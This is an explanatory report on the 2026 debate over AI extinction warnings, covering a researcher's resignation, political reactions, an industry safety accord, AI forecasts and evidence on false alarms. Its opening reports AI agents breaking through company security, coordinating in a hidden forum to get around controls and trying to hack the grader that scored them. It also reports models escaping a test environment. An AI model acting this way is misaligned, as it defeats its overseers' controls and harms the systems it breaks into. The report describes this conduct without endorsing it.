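Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models. Centrum.cz's *Experti popsali, jak by AI mohla vyhubit lidstvo* reports that in July more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke through the company's security. The agents had been given an impossible task by mistake and went looking for the answers elsewhere. They set up a hidden forum in shared storage, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages to coordinate and get around controls.

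Amodei adds that the agents also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their work, and that some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also broke out of a test environment and reached real computer systems, and that OpenAI and Anthropic announced their incidents about a week apart. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring.

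People who warn about AI had never had such a concrete example. It supports the first step of their argument, that AI systems can do harm nobody intended. It is much weaker evidence that competition makes developers careless, because a company with no rivals could also have set an impossible task by mistake.

### From a resignation to a call for slower development

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

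Much of his thread was about the race. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he thought, but they believed that if they didn't get there first, someone less careful would. He called this a "hubristic gamble". He thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American companies more feasible, but he was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on improving models.

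Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not "clearly on track" to have one. His figure is a personal estimate, but it isn't far from other researchers' estimates. Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming mainly because it covers only ten years.

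Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Two things had changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

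The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The technology blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two agreed on the problem but not on what to do about it. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei ruled out halting model training. Coxon also thought that a private company shouldn't be making such decisions.

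Sam Altman supported the essay, writing that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness", and said the government would have to help with international coordination. OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but then said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This differs from Amodei's proposal, because a company that keeps improving its models in private is still racing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

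### Trump's reply

On Monday 14 September, Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He later suggested that the people asking for guardrails were the ones who had warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax (Associated Press, in Business Standard). Basu writes that Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and that he accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

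Calling the warning a hoax lets a supporter reject it without thinking about AI. Anyone who already believes that climate change and the Russia investigation were hoaxes can count the warning as another. But the people giving it didn't fit this pattern very well. They were mostly heads of technology companies, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the danger "scary as hell" days before.

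Democrats helped make the dispute partisan. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, said the danger was "very real, despite what Donald Trump has to say". Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said Trump looked as if he had "nodded off again". Even so, about half of Republicans told pollsters later that month that AI was developing too fast.

Trump's denial was also less complete than the word "hoax" suggests. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports that he told the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, by telephone that "we have to be a little bit careful" and act prudently, but without stopping an industry. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The second claim implies that AI can be harmful. He most firmly rejected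 the idea of an AI takeover and any slowdown, and was vaguer about whether AI is dangerous in other ways.

### Suspicion about motives

The week before, David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and competition from open-source AI. Sacks has also said that the "Doomer Industrial Complex" includes former Biden officials. Vice President Vance said the companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The investor Brad Gerstner complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought hid a political agenda. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, the culture journalist Tenbarge (2026) saw a campaign by billionaires to profit from people's panic.

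There is some evidence that Coxon planned the publicity for his resignation, as most people with something to announce would. According to paddo, *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon said he had revised the text several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it (Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt jeder Jacob Coxon*). None of this suggests that he made up his fears or that anyone paid him to express them.

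Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", meaning that the request made no business sense. Smith also argued that the request was bad for profits, because slower progress would let upstart competitors catch up, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that the executives making it must be sincere.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a column for GZERO Media, doubted that a slowdown would hurt AI companies so much. He argued that they were having trouble financing and building data centres, so a slower pace might suit them, and that excitement about powerful models would help them sell shares. Bremmer's argument gets some support from Amodei's essay, in which Amodei promises that developers would keep their "commercial advantage" under coordinated pacing. A limit that binds all the leading companies hurts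 each of them much less than Smith supposes. But a sincere person would also design the plan that way, since rivals probably wouldn't agree to it otherwise.

Jensen Huang, by contrast, had a financial interest in calming fears about AI. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, and stocks slipped that morning partly because investors thought a slower build-out would reduce demand for chips. When Trump telephoned the summit during Huang's on-stage interview, Huang put the call on speaker and agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI. Anyone who distrusts Amodei's warning because of a profit motive has as much reason to distrust Huang's reassurance, though both men may well believe what they say.

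### The argument about China

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the race-to-win argument without ridiculing anyone. He warned that legislatures tend to respond with "red tape and hyper regulation", and that losing the American edge in AI would endanger national security. He also expected the companies to come to the White House to discuss their responsibility for safety and the government's role, if any.

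Vance said that America was in an AI arms race with China, and Trump wrote that China was the only one happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Beijing's public statements don't suggest that it was especially happy. In one that Bremmer quotes, Beijing complains that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" disrupt the governance of AI. China was meanwhile pressing ahead with its own open models, so Johnson's worry doesn't depend on Trump's claim being true.

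Smith, who wanted a slowdown, called the fear of being overtaken by China "incredibly reasonable", because America's lead was so small. Altman in effect admitted the same when he asked for help with international coordination. Their disagreement with Johnson was about whether China could be persuaded to slow down too.

### Sceptics who still wanted regulation

Bremmer rejected the prediction of extinction but accepted much of the warning about a race. He thought the story of how AI would destroy the world was vague. When an interviewer pressed Coxon for details, Coxon mentioned a new virus, or a hacking spree that brought down critical infrastructure. Bremmer called these crisis risks, which could kill people and cause panic without ending civilisation. He also recalled earlier panics about printing, radio and television. But he expected AI to cause serious crises, and he wanted an independent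 international body, something like a global central bank, to govern it. He thought the prospects for this were poor because Washington and Beijing were both concentrating on winning.

Smith tried to supply the missing mechanism. He argued that a superintelligent system could design a lethal virus, and that an angry teenager or a swarm of agents cheating on a test could order it from a careless laboratory. Many biologists reply that nobody has the data to design such a virus. Smith advises his readers to ignore them, because experts in other fields have also underestimated AI. His example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which AI had just solved. But proving a theorem requires no new measurements, and the biologists' objection is that the measurements needed to design the virus don't exist. Smith is right that forecasts of what AI can't do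 have often failed, which makes the biologists' confidence questionable but doesn't show that they are wrong.

Others objected that the people giving the warning weren't experts on the danger. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that the agents had attacked, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Coxon had also spent little time at Anthropic. He joined in May according to *The Washington Post* and in July according to another account, and some critics said he had been there for only six weeks. The objection is weaker against Hubinger, whose job is to study whether AI can be controlled, or against Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

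An essayist in Prospect goes further and asks why the people who build AI should count as the experts at all. The essayist complains that journalists hardly examined where the claims came from, citing the BBC presenter whose only reply to Hinton was "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender argues in the essay that countering the companies' power requires many kinds of expertise. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, fears that rules built around a "future fantasy" would neglect the technology people already have. The essayist thinks decades of stories about robots, from the 1920 play *R.U.R.* to *The Terminator*, have prepared the public to believe the industry's account of its own genius.

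It's a fair point that knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify anyone to predict what happens to a society, or how a pandemic would spread. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes a similar complaint about engineers who give percentage odds of extinction with no basis for calculating them. But much of the Prospect essay is about whether machines can be conscious or resemble human minds. The danger doesn't depend on either, because agents can break into systems, as they did at Hugging Face, whether or not they are conscious.

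Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about AI, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do any time soon, but still found the account "disconcerting (and plausible)". Talking Points Memo's writer noticed that critics, mostly left-leaning, had dismissed the warning as more industry propaganda, and thought they had done so too reflexively.

*The contagion of fear* (2026), an engineer's piece in The Observation Deck, compares the episode to a prank he regretted. As a first-year student, he and some friends ran into a room full of humanities students and shouted that a computer virus had escaped. People screamed, pulled out cables and fled, and the pranksters couldn't calm them down. The story shows how quickly alarm spreads among people who can't check a claim. But the pranksters knew there was no virus, while Coxon and Hubinger appear to believe what they said.

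### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about the idea behind the warnings, that AI could become much more intelligent than people. Pinker made four arguments in an open letter. The first was that "doomers" treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment.

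Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. If this continues, he argued, they will at some point overtake people. He accepted that AI is better at some tasks than others, but thought a system that keeps improving should eventually surpass people even at its weakest tasks.

He also offered evidence that intelligence behaves like one quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The same seems to be true of AI. Alexander cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and programming.

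He drew a comic parallel with a 2017 paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans. Its argument is that size can't be one quantity, because some people are tall and thin and others short and fat. But vague words like "larger" cause trouble mainly in close cases, and a cruise ship is obviously larger than a person.

Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add two trophies and one, but GPT-4 could do this. In 2023 he pointed to another simple failure and doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Models have since solved famous problems in mathematics.

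Alexander makes a much stronger case than Pinker on whether AI will keep getting more capable. His replies are weaker on Pinker's other point, about observation and experiment. Even a brilliant chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish, and so would a superintelligence that needed laboratory results. This would slow a takeover and give people more chances to notice it, but it wouldn't obviously prevent one, since the system could run experiments itself or persuade people to run them.

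Not all the scorn in this argument comes from the sceptics. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because duelling was illegal. Pinker (2026) continued the argument in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom so that a person can support the first without believing in the second.

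### Why this warning spread

Coxon said little that others hadn't said before him. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. A similar resignation from Anthropic by Mrinank Sharma in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Coxon's had 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's. (One person can account for several views, so far fewer people than that will have read it.)

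The explanation paddo prefers is what colleagues said in the replies. People inside the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations. This time Hubinger confirmed the claim and put a number on it, other Anthropic researchers agreed, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution". Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as a preference cascade, in which people who privately hold a view begin to say it openly once they see others do so.

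Colleagues' support can't be the whole explanation. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, much more support than Coxon got, yet it caused far less stir. Perhaps the wording made the difference. The July statement asked the government to support tools for slowing down, while Hubinger gave journalists an estimate of a one-in-ten chance that everyone would die.

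Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, reports her colleagues' suggestion that the Hugging Face attack had made the danger tangible, and that people were already worried about data centres and jobs. Both probably made the audience more receptive, but neither explains the timing well. The July statement also came after the attack, and the share of Americans who expected AI to harm them in daily life had barely changed between March and September. Smith suggests that AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem may have alarmed people too, though he says he doesn't really know why the post spread.

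Kleine Zeitung draws attention to how Coxon's thread was launched. Coxon had written in short, sharp sentences that suited X's algorithm, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI researcher, shared the thread with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes. Coxon then gave interviews to national news programmes, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously. The launch surely helped, but Kokotajlo's own contacts hadn't made him famous after he resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024.

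Lichtenberg says that the Overton window, the range of ideas people consider respectable, had widened, but this describes the change without explaining it. His account of the political response is more useful. Within about two days, Cruz had expressed alarm, Bernie Sanders was working on a bill, and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty. None of the earlier resignations had produced a similar response.

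Luck may have played a large part. People share what others are already sharing, so a small early advantage can become an enormous one, and we can't know how far the post would have spread without Hubinger's reply. Amodei's essay does not seem to have caused the initial spread, because the post had passed 100 million views before he published it. It more likely kept the story going and gave Trump someone more important than Coxon to answer.

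### The accord and a new name for AI

On 29 September, about two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, among others, attended but didn't sign.

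Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord also does not specify who the auditors will be or how they will test the models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

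One of the promises is that models will not hack into systems in unintended ways, so Trump had signed a document that treats dangers like the one at Hugging Face as real. The accord contains nothing about slowing down, and at the ceremony he repeated that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The administration had moved somewhat closer to accepting that AI can get out of control, but had hardly changed its position on the race.

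On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October he posted that the White House considered anyone who used the old term to be "THE ENEMY" (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*). Musk said he would rename his AI unit SpaceXSI, and Jeff Bezos liked the change because "artificial" isn't flattering.

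The new name is nearly identical to a term the warnings rely on. Researchers use "superintelligence" for something nobody has built yet. If every chatbot is called a super intelligence, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban chatbots. In November a writer for Common Dreams had to explain that a Meta executive who used the word didn't mean it in Trump's sense. The confusion may be accidental, since Trump's stated reason for the name was that "super" is the best word.

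### Calls for limits in November

The White House had also agreed in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step in the direction Amodei wanted. He welcomed it in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He also proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace development at the frontier. The proposal went well beyond the draft bill that had leaked from Anthropic in October. Outside evaluators had already begun work at Anthropic. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

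Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. He urged the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its present course. The week before, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and Washington to negotiate a deal with China.

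Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Sanders and the Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders's September bill would impose both, but it had not become law by early December. Some opponents of the AI companies still rejected the premise of these warnings. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger came from the "technofascists" who control the software.

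## Failed predictions, false alarms and the charge of alarmism

Critics who call AI warnings alarmist often cite earlier predictions of technological doom that didn't come true. That record counts heavily against anyone who says catastrophe is nearly certain by a given date, but much less against someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance. Over the past 18 months, however, most predictions of what AI would be able to do have turned out too cautious.

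### A century of predicted catastrophes

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay in Palladium, makes the fullest version of the charge of alarmism. It notes that people have at various times expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to end civilisation, and that civilisation is still here. The essayist concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

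The essayist finds no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. In the later nineteenth century, some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public paid little attention. After the First World War, nearly every commentator in the West began to fear that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. The essayist suspects that a common pattern lies behind these fears, whether or not any particular one is plausible. If that's right, the number of people who fear AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

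In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from around 2023 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, James Lewis calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. He notes that *The New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s, writers thought the planet couldn't sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Lewis assumes the AI warnings are wrong too and asks only why people make them. He blames decades of films inspired by nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government, and an internet that rewards frightening stories. He fears the warnings will lead to rules that stifle economies and hurt poorer people most.

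Some of his examples are weak. He accepts that nuclear war could have killed hundreds of millions of people, so at least one famous warning concerned a real danger. He also mocks a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But a pandemic did begin by the end of that year, and the 7 million includes only confirmed deaths; estimates that include unrecorded deaths are at least twice as high. Trump's comparison of AI with climate change is also weak, because the planet has warmed much as climate scientists said it would.

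Palladium's essayist is more careful, and grants that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning. Even so, any list like this is biased. The only warnings of human extinction it can contain are failed ones, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

Such lists also mix warnings that a catastrophe might happen with predictions that it will. Suppose forecasters warn of five unrelated catastrophes and accurately give each a 10 percent chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the most likely result is that all five warnings look like failures. If the accurate figure were 90 percent for each, the chance that none happens would be 1 in 100,000.

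### What a quiet decade shows

The same arithmetic applies to a single warning. Suppose a listener gives even odds to two views of AI, one in which the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent per decade and one in which it is 0.1 percent. Then a decade passes without a catastrophe.

If half of 20,000 such decades were in worlds where the higher figure is right, 9,000 of those 10,000 decades would be quiet, as would 9,990 of the other 10,000. So 9,000 of the 18,990 quiet decades come from the more dangerous worlds, and her belief in the higher figure should fall from 50 percent to about 47 percent. After five quiet decades it would still be 37 percent, and it would take about 210 years of quiet to fall to 10 percent.

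The table repeats the calculation for other warners. The listener always starts with even odds between the warner's figure and 0.1 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe this decade, according to the warner | Her belief in that figure after a quiet decade |
|---|---|
| 1% | just under 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Confident predictions with a date lose the most credibility when they fail, because people know when to check them and are very surprised if something described as highly likely hasn't happened by then. A prediction that AI will destroy humanity "eventually" can't be checked this way because it has no date.

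The example assumes that the risk is the same in every decade, which isn't true of AI. Most people who give these warnings expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, so quiet years with weaker systems provide little evidence about it. That is a reasonable reply, but if no quiet period can ever count against a warning, critics have some reason to be suspicious of it.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

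The best-known forecast with specific dates is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research while racing against American rivals and China. Superintelligence arrives during 2027 and, in one of the two endings, outwits world leaders and destroys humanity.

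Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record by then. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast could mistake it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the next four years.

The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence than the group had. When the work began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he saw an even chance of AGI. By publication it was only his mode, the single most likely year. Someone might give 2027 a 15 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wrote down what it thought most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. The exact goals it gave the AI, for instance, had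 perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives both men's medians for AGI over the years.

| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
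| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported the later dates in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The group complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely date (the mode) with its new median, which exaggerated the change. Over nine months, Kokotajlo's median had still moved more than two years later.

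The next month the group graded its own predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, or 75 percent with a different way of averaging, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast.

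One error bears directly on race warnings. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group judged the real lead among the top American companies to be two months at most. A company with so short a lead has very little time to work on safety before a rival overtakes it.

After that the estimates moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still. The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent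 chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason was a report by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4 percent chance of this much acceleration by November. They had badly underestimated the acceleration, which is the opposite of the error that people who complain of alarmism have in mind.

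Outsiders can't check the report properly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the forecasts are still too aggressive. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply, and that the gap from the *AI 2027* trend grew between June and October. But he had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right.

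In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months about their own progress.

### How other forecasters did

*AI 2027* looks better when compared with other people's forecasts. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, even though superforecasters have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

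Some forecasts have underestimated AI progress, so if failed forecasts are a reason to stop listening to someone, they are a reason to stop listening to many sceptics too. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Alexander traces Pinker's doubts about further progress back to 2019, when GPT-2 was new.

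Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, for example, and the best score was 40.7 percent. The one large miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 points. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now, even though they underestimated what AI could do.

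People who argue for racing to win have also made forecasts with specific dates. Aschenbrenner predicted that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable advantage. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks this forecast as wrong because the best Chinese models were only three to six months behind. His prediction of AGI by 2027 was still open.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

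A capability forecast can be right without showing what harm to expect. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked what kind of machine would supply it. Even if the forecast was perfect, it was no help, because the computing power ended up in laptops and games consoles.

Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, tries to make vague predictions testable by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everyone's death. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast a range of disasters caused by AI, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe losses of that size and score the forecasts. If the smaller disasters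 happen sooner than expected, the larger ones should seem more likely too.

Those AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger put the chance of a worse outcome at more than 10 percent within a decade, which is at least twice their figure for 2050. Nobody can yet show which estimate is more accurate. Even Hinton, who thought Hubinger's figure reasonable, said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

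The scoring does undermine the position of people who ignored the warnings because they thought powerful AI was many decades away, since that forecast has done badly. It doesn't test the forecast of people who expect powerful AI soon but think developers will keep it under control.

### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

Much of the best evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings comes from tornado warnings in the United States. About three-quarters of these warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area and period the warning covers.

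Simmons and Sutter found evidence for the fable of the boy who cried wolf. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares parts of the country where different shares of warnings had been false. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, even after Simmons and Sutter accounted for the strength of the storm and the length of notice. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, cite an increase of 29 to 40 percent from the pair's work. But we can't tell from casualty figures who ignored a warning, and some other difference between the areas could explain the result.

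Trainor and colleagues therefore asked people, within a month of the storm, what they had actually done. The false alarm rate in a person's county predicted whether they took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. It's hard to see how people could lose faith in warnings because of an error rate they hadn't noticed, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result.

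A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the share of false alarms nor the number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action. In the average respondent's county, nearly nine in ten warnings over the previous five years had been false, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where all of them had been. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because those who watch the weather closely notice false alarms and also act on warnings.

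Studies of hurricanes and floods have mostly found no effect from false alarms either. But Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others in which false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the National Weather Service. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80 percent of warnings were false, says he has no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011. The evidence is mixed, and false alarms may well do some harm, but people don't stop responding altogether, even when most warnings are false.

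Even a good warning system will produce many false alarms. If being caught in the open by a tornado is a hundred times as bad as taking shelter, people should shelter whenever the chance of a tornado is above 1 percent. A forecaster who follows that rule could be wrong most of the time and still be giving good advice. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* describes warning systems that weigh predictions against losses in this way, as well as agencies' fear that people will stop believing them. Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more storms and give less notice.

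The public probably tolerates fewer false alarms about AI than about tornadoes. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, while slowing an industry costs a great deal. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, and most people have seen pictures of a wrecked town. No AI catastrophe has followed a warning, so people who warn about AI can't point to one they predicted correctly.

Still, polls show no sign that the American public has tired of the warnings. No catastrophe followed the open letters of 2023, yet concern about AI in Pew's surveys has held steady since then. If false alarms worked as they do in the fable, concern should have fallen, though AI's improvement over the same period may have offset some loss of trust.

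### Telling a false alarm from a successful one

Sometimes a predicted disaster does not happen because people acted on the warning. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation of Climate‐Informed Early Warning*, a review of warning systems for diseases such as dengue, describes how successful prevention leaves no visible outbreak, so people start to doubt the warning and may ignore the next one.

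The year 2000 computer problem is the usual example of an alleged false alarm. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might read "00" as 1900 and fail at the turn of the century. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had prevented a disaster, others that the danger had been exaggerated. Sceptics point out that some countries spent far less and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers, and that many used software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. Both sides are probably partly right, since some repairs were essential and others were a waste of money.

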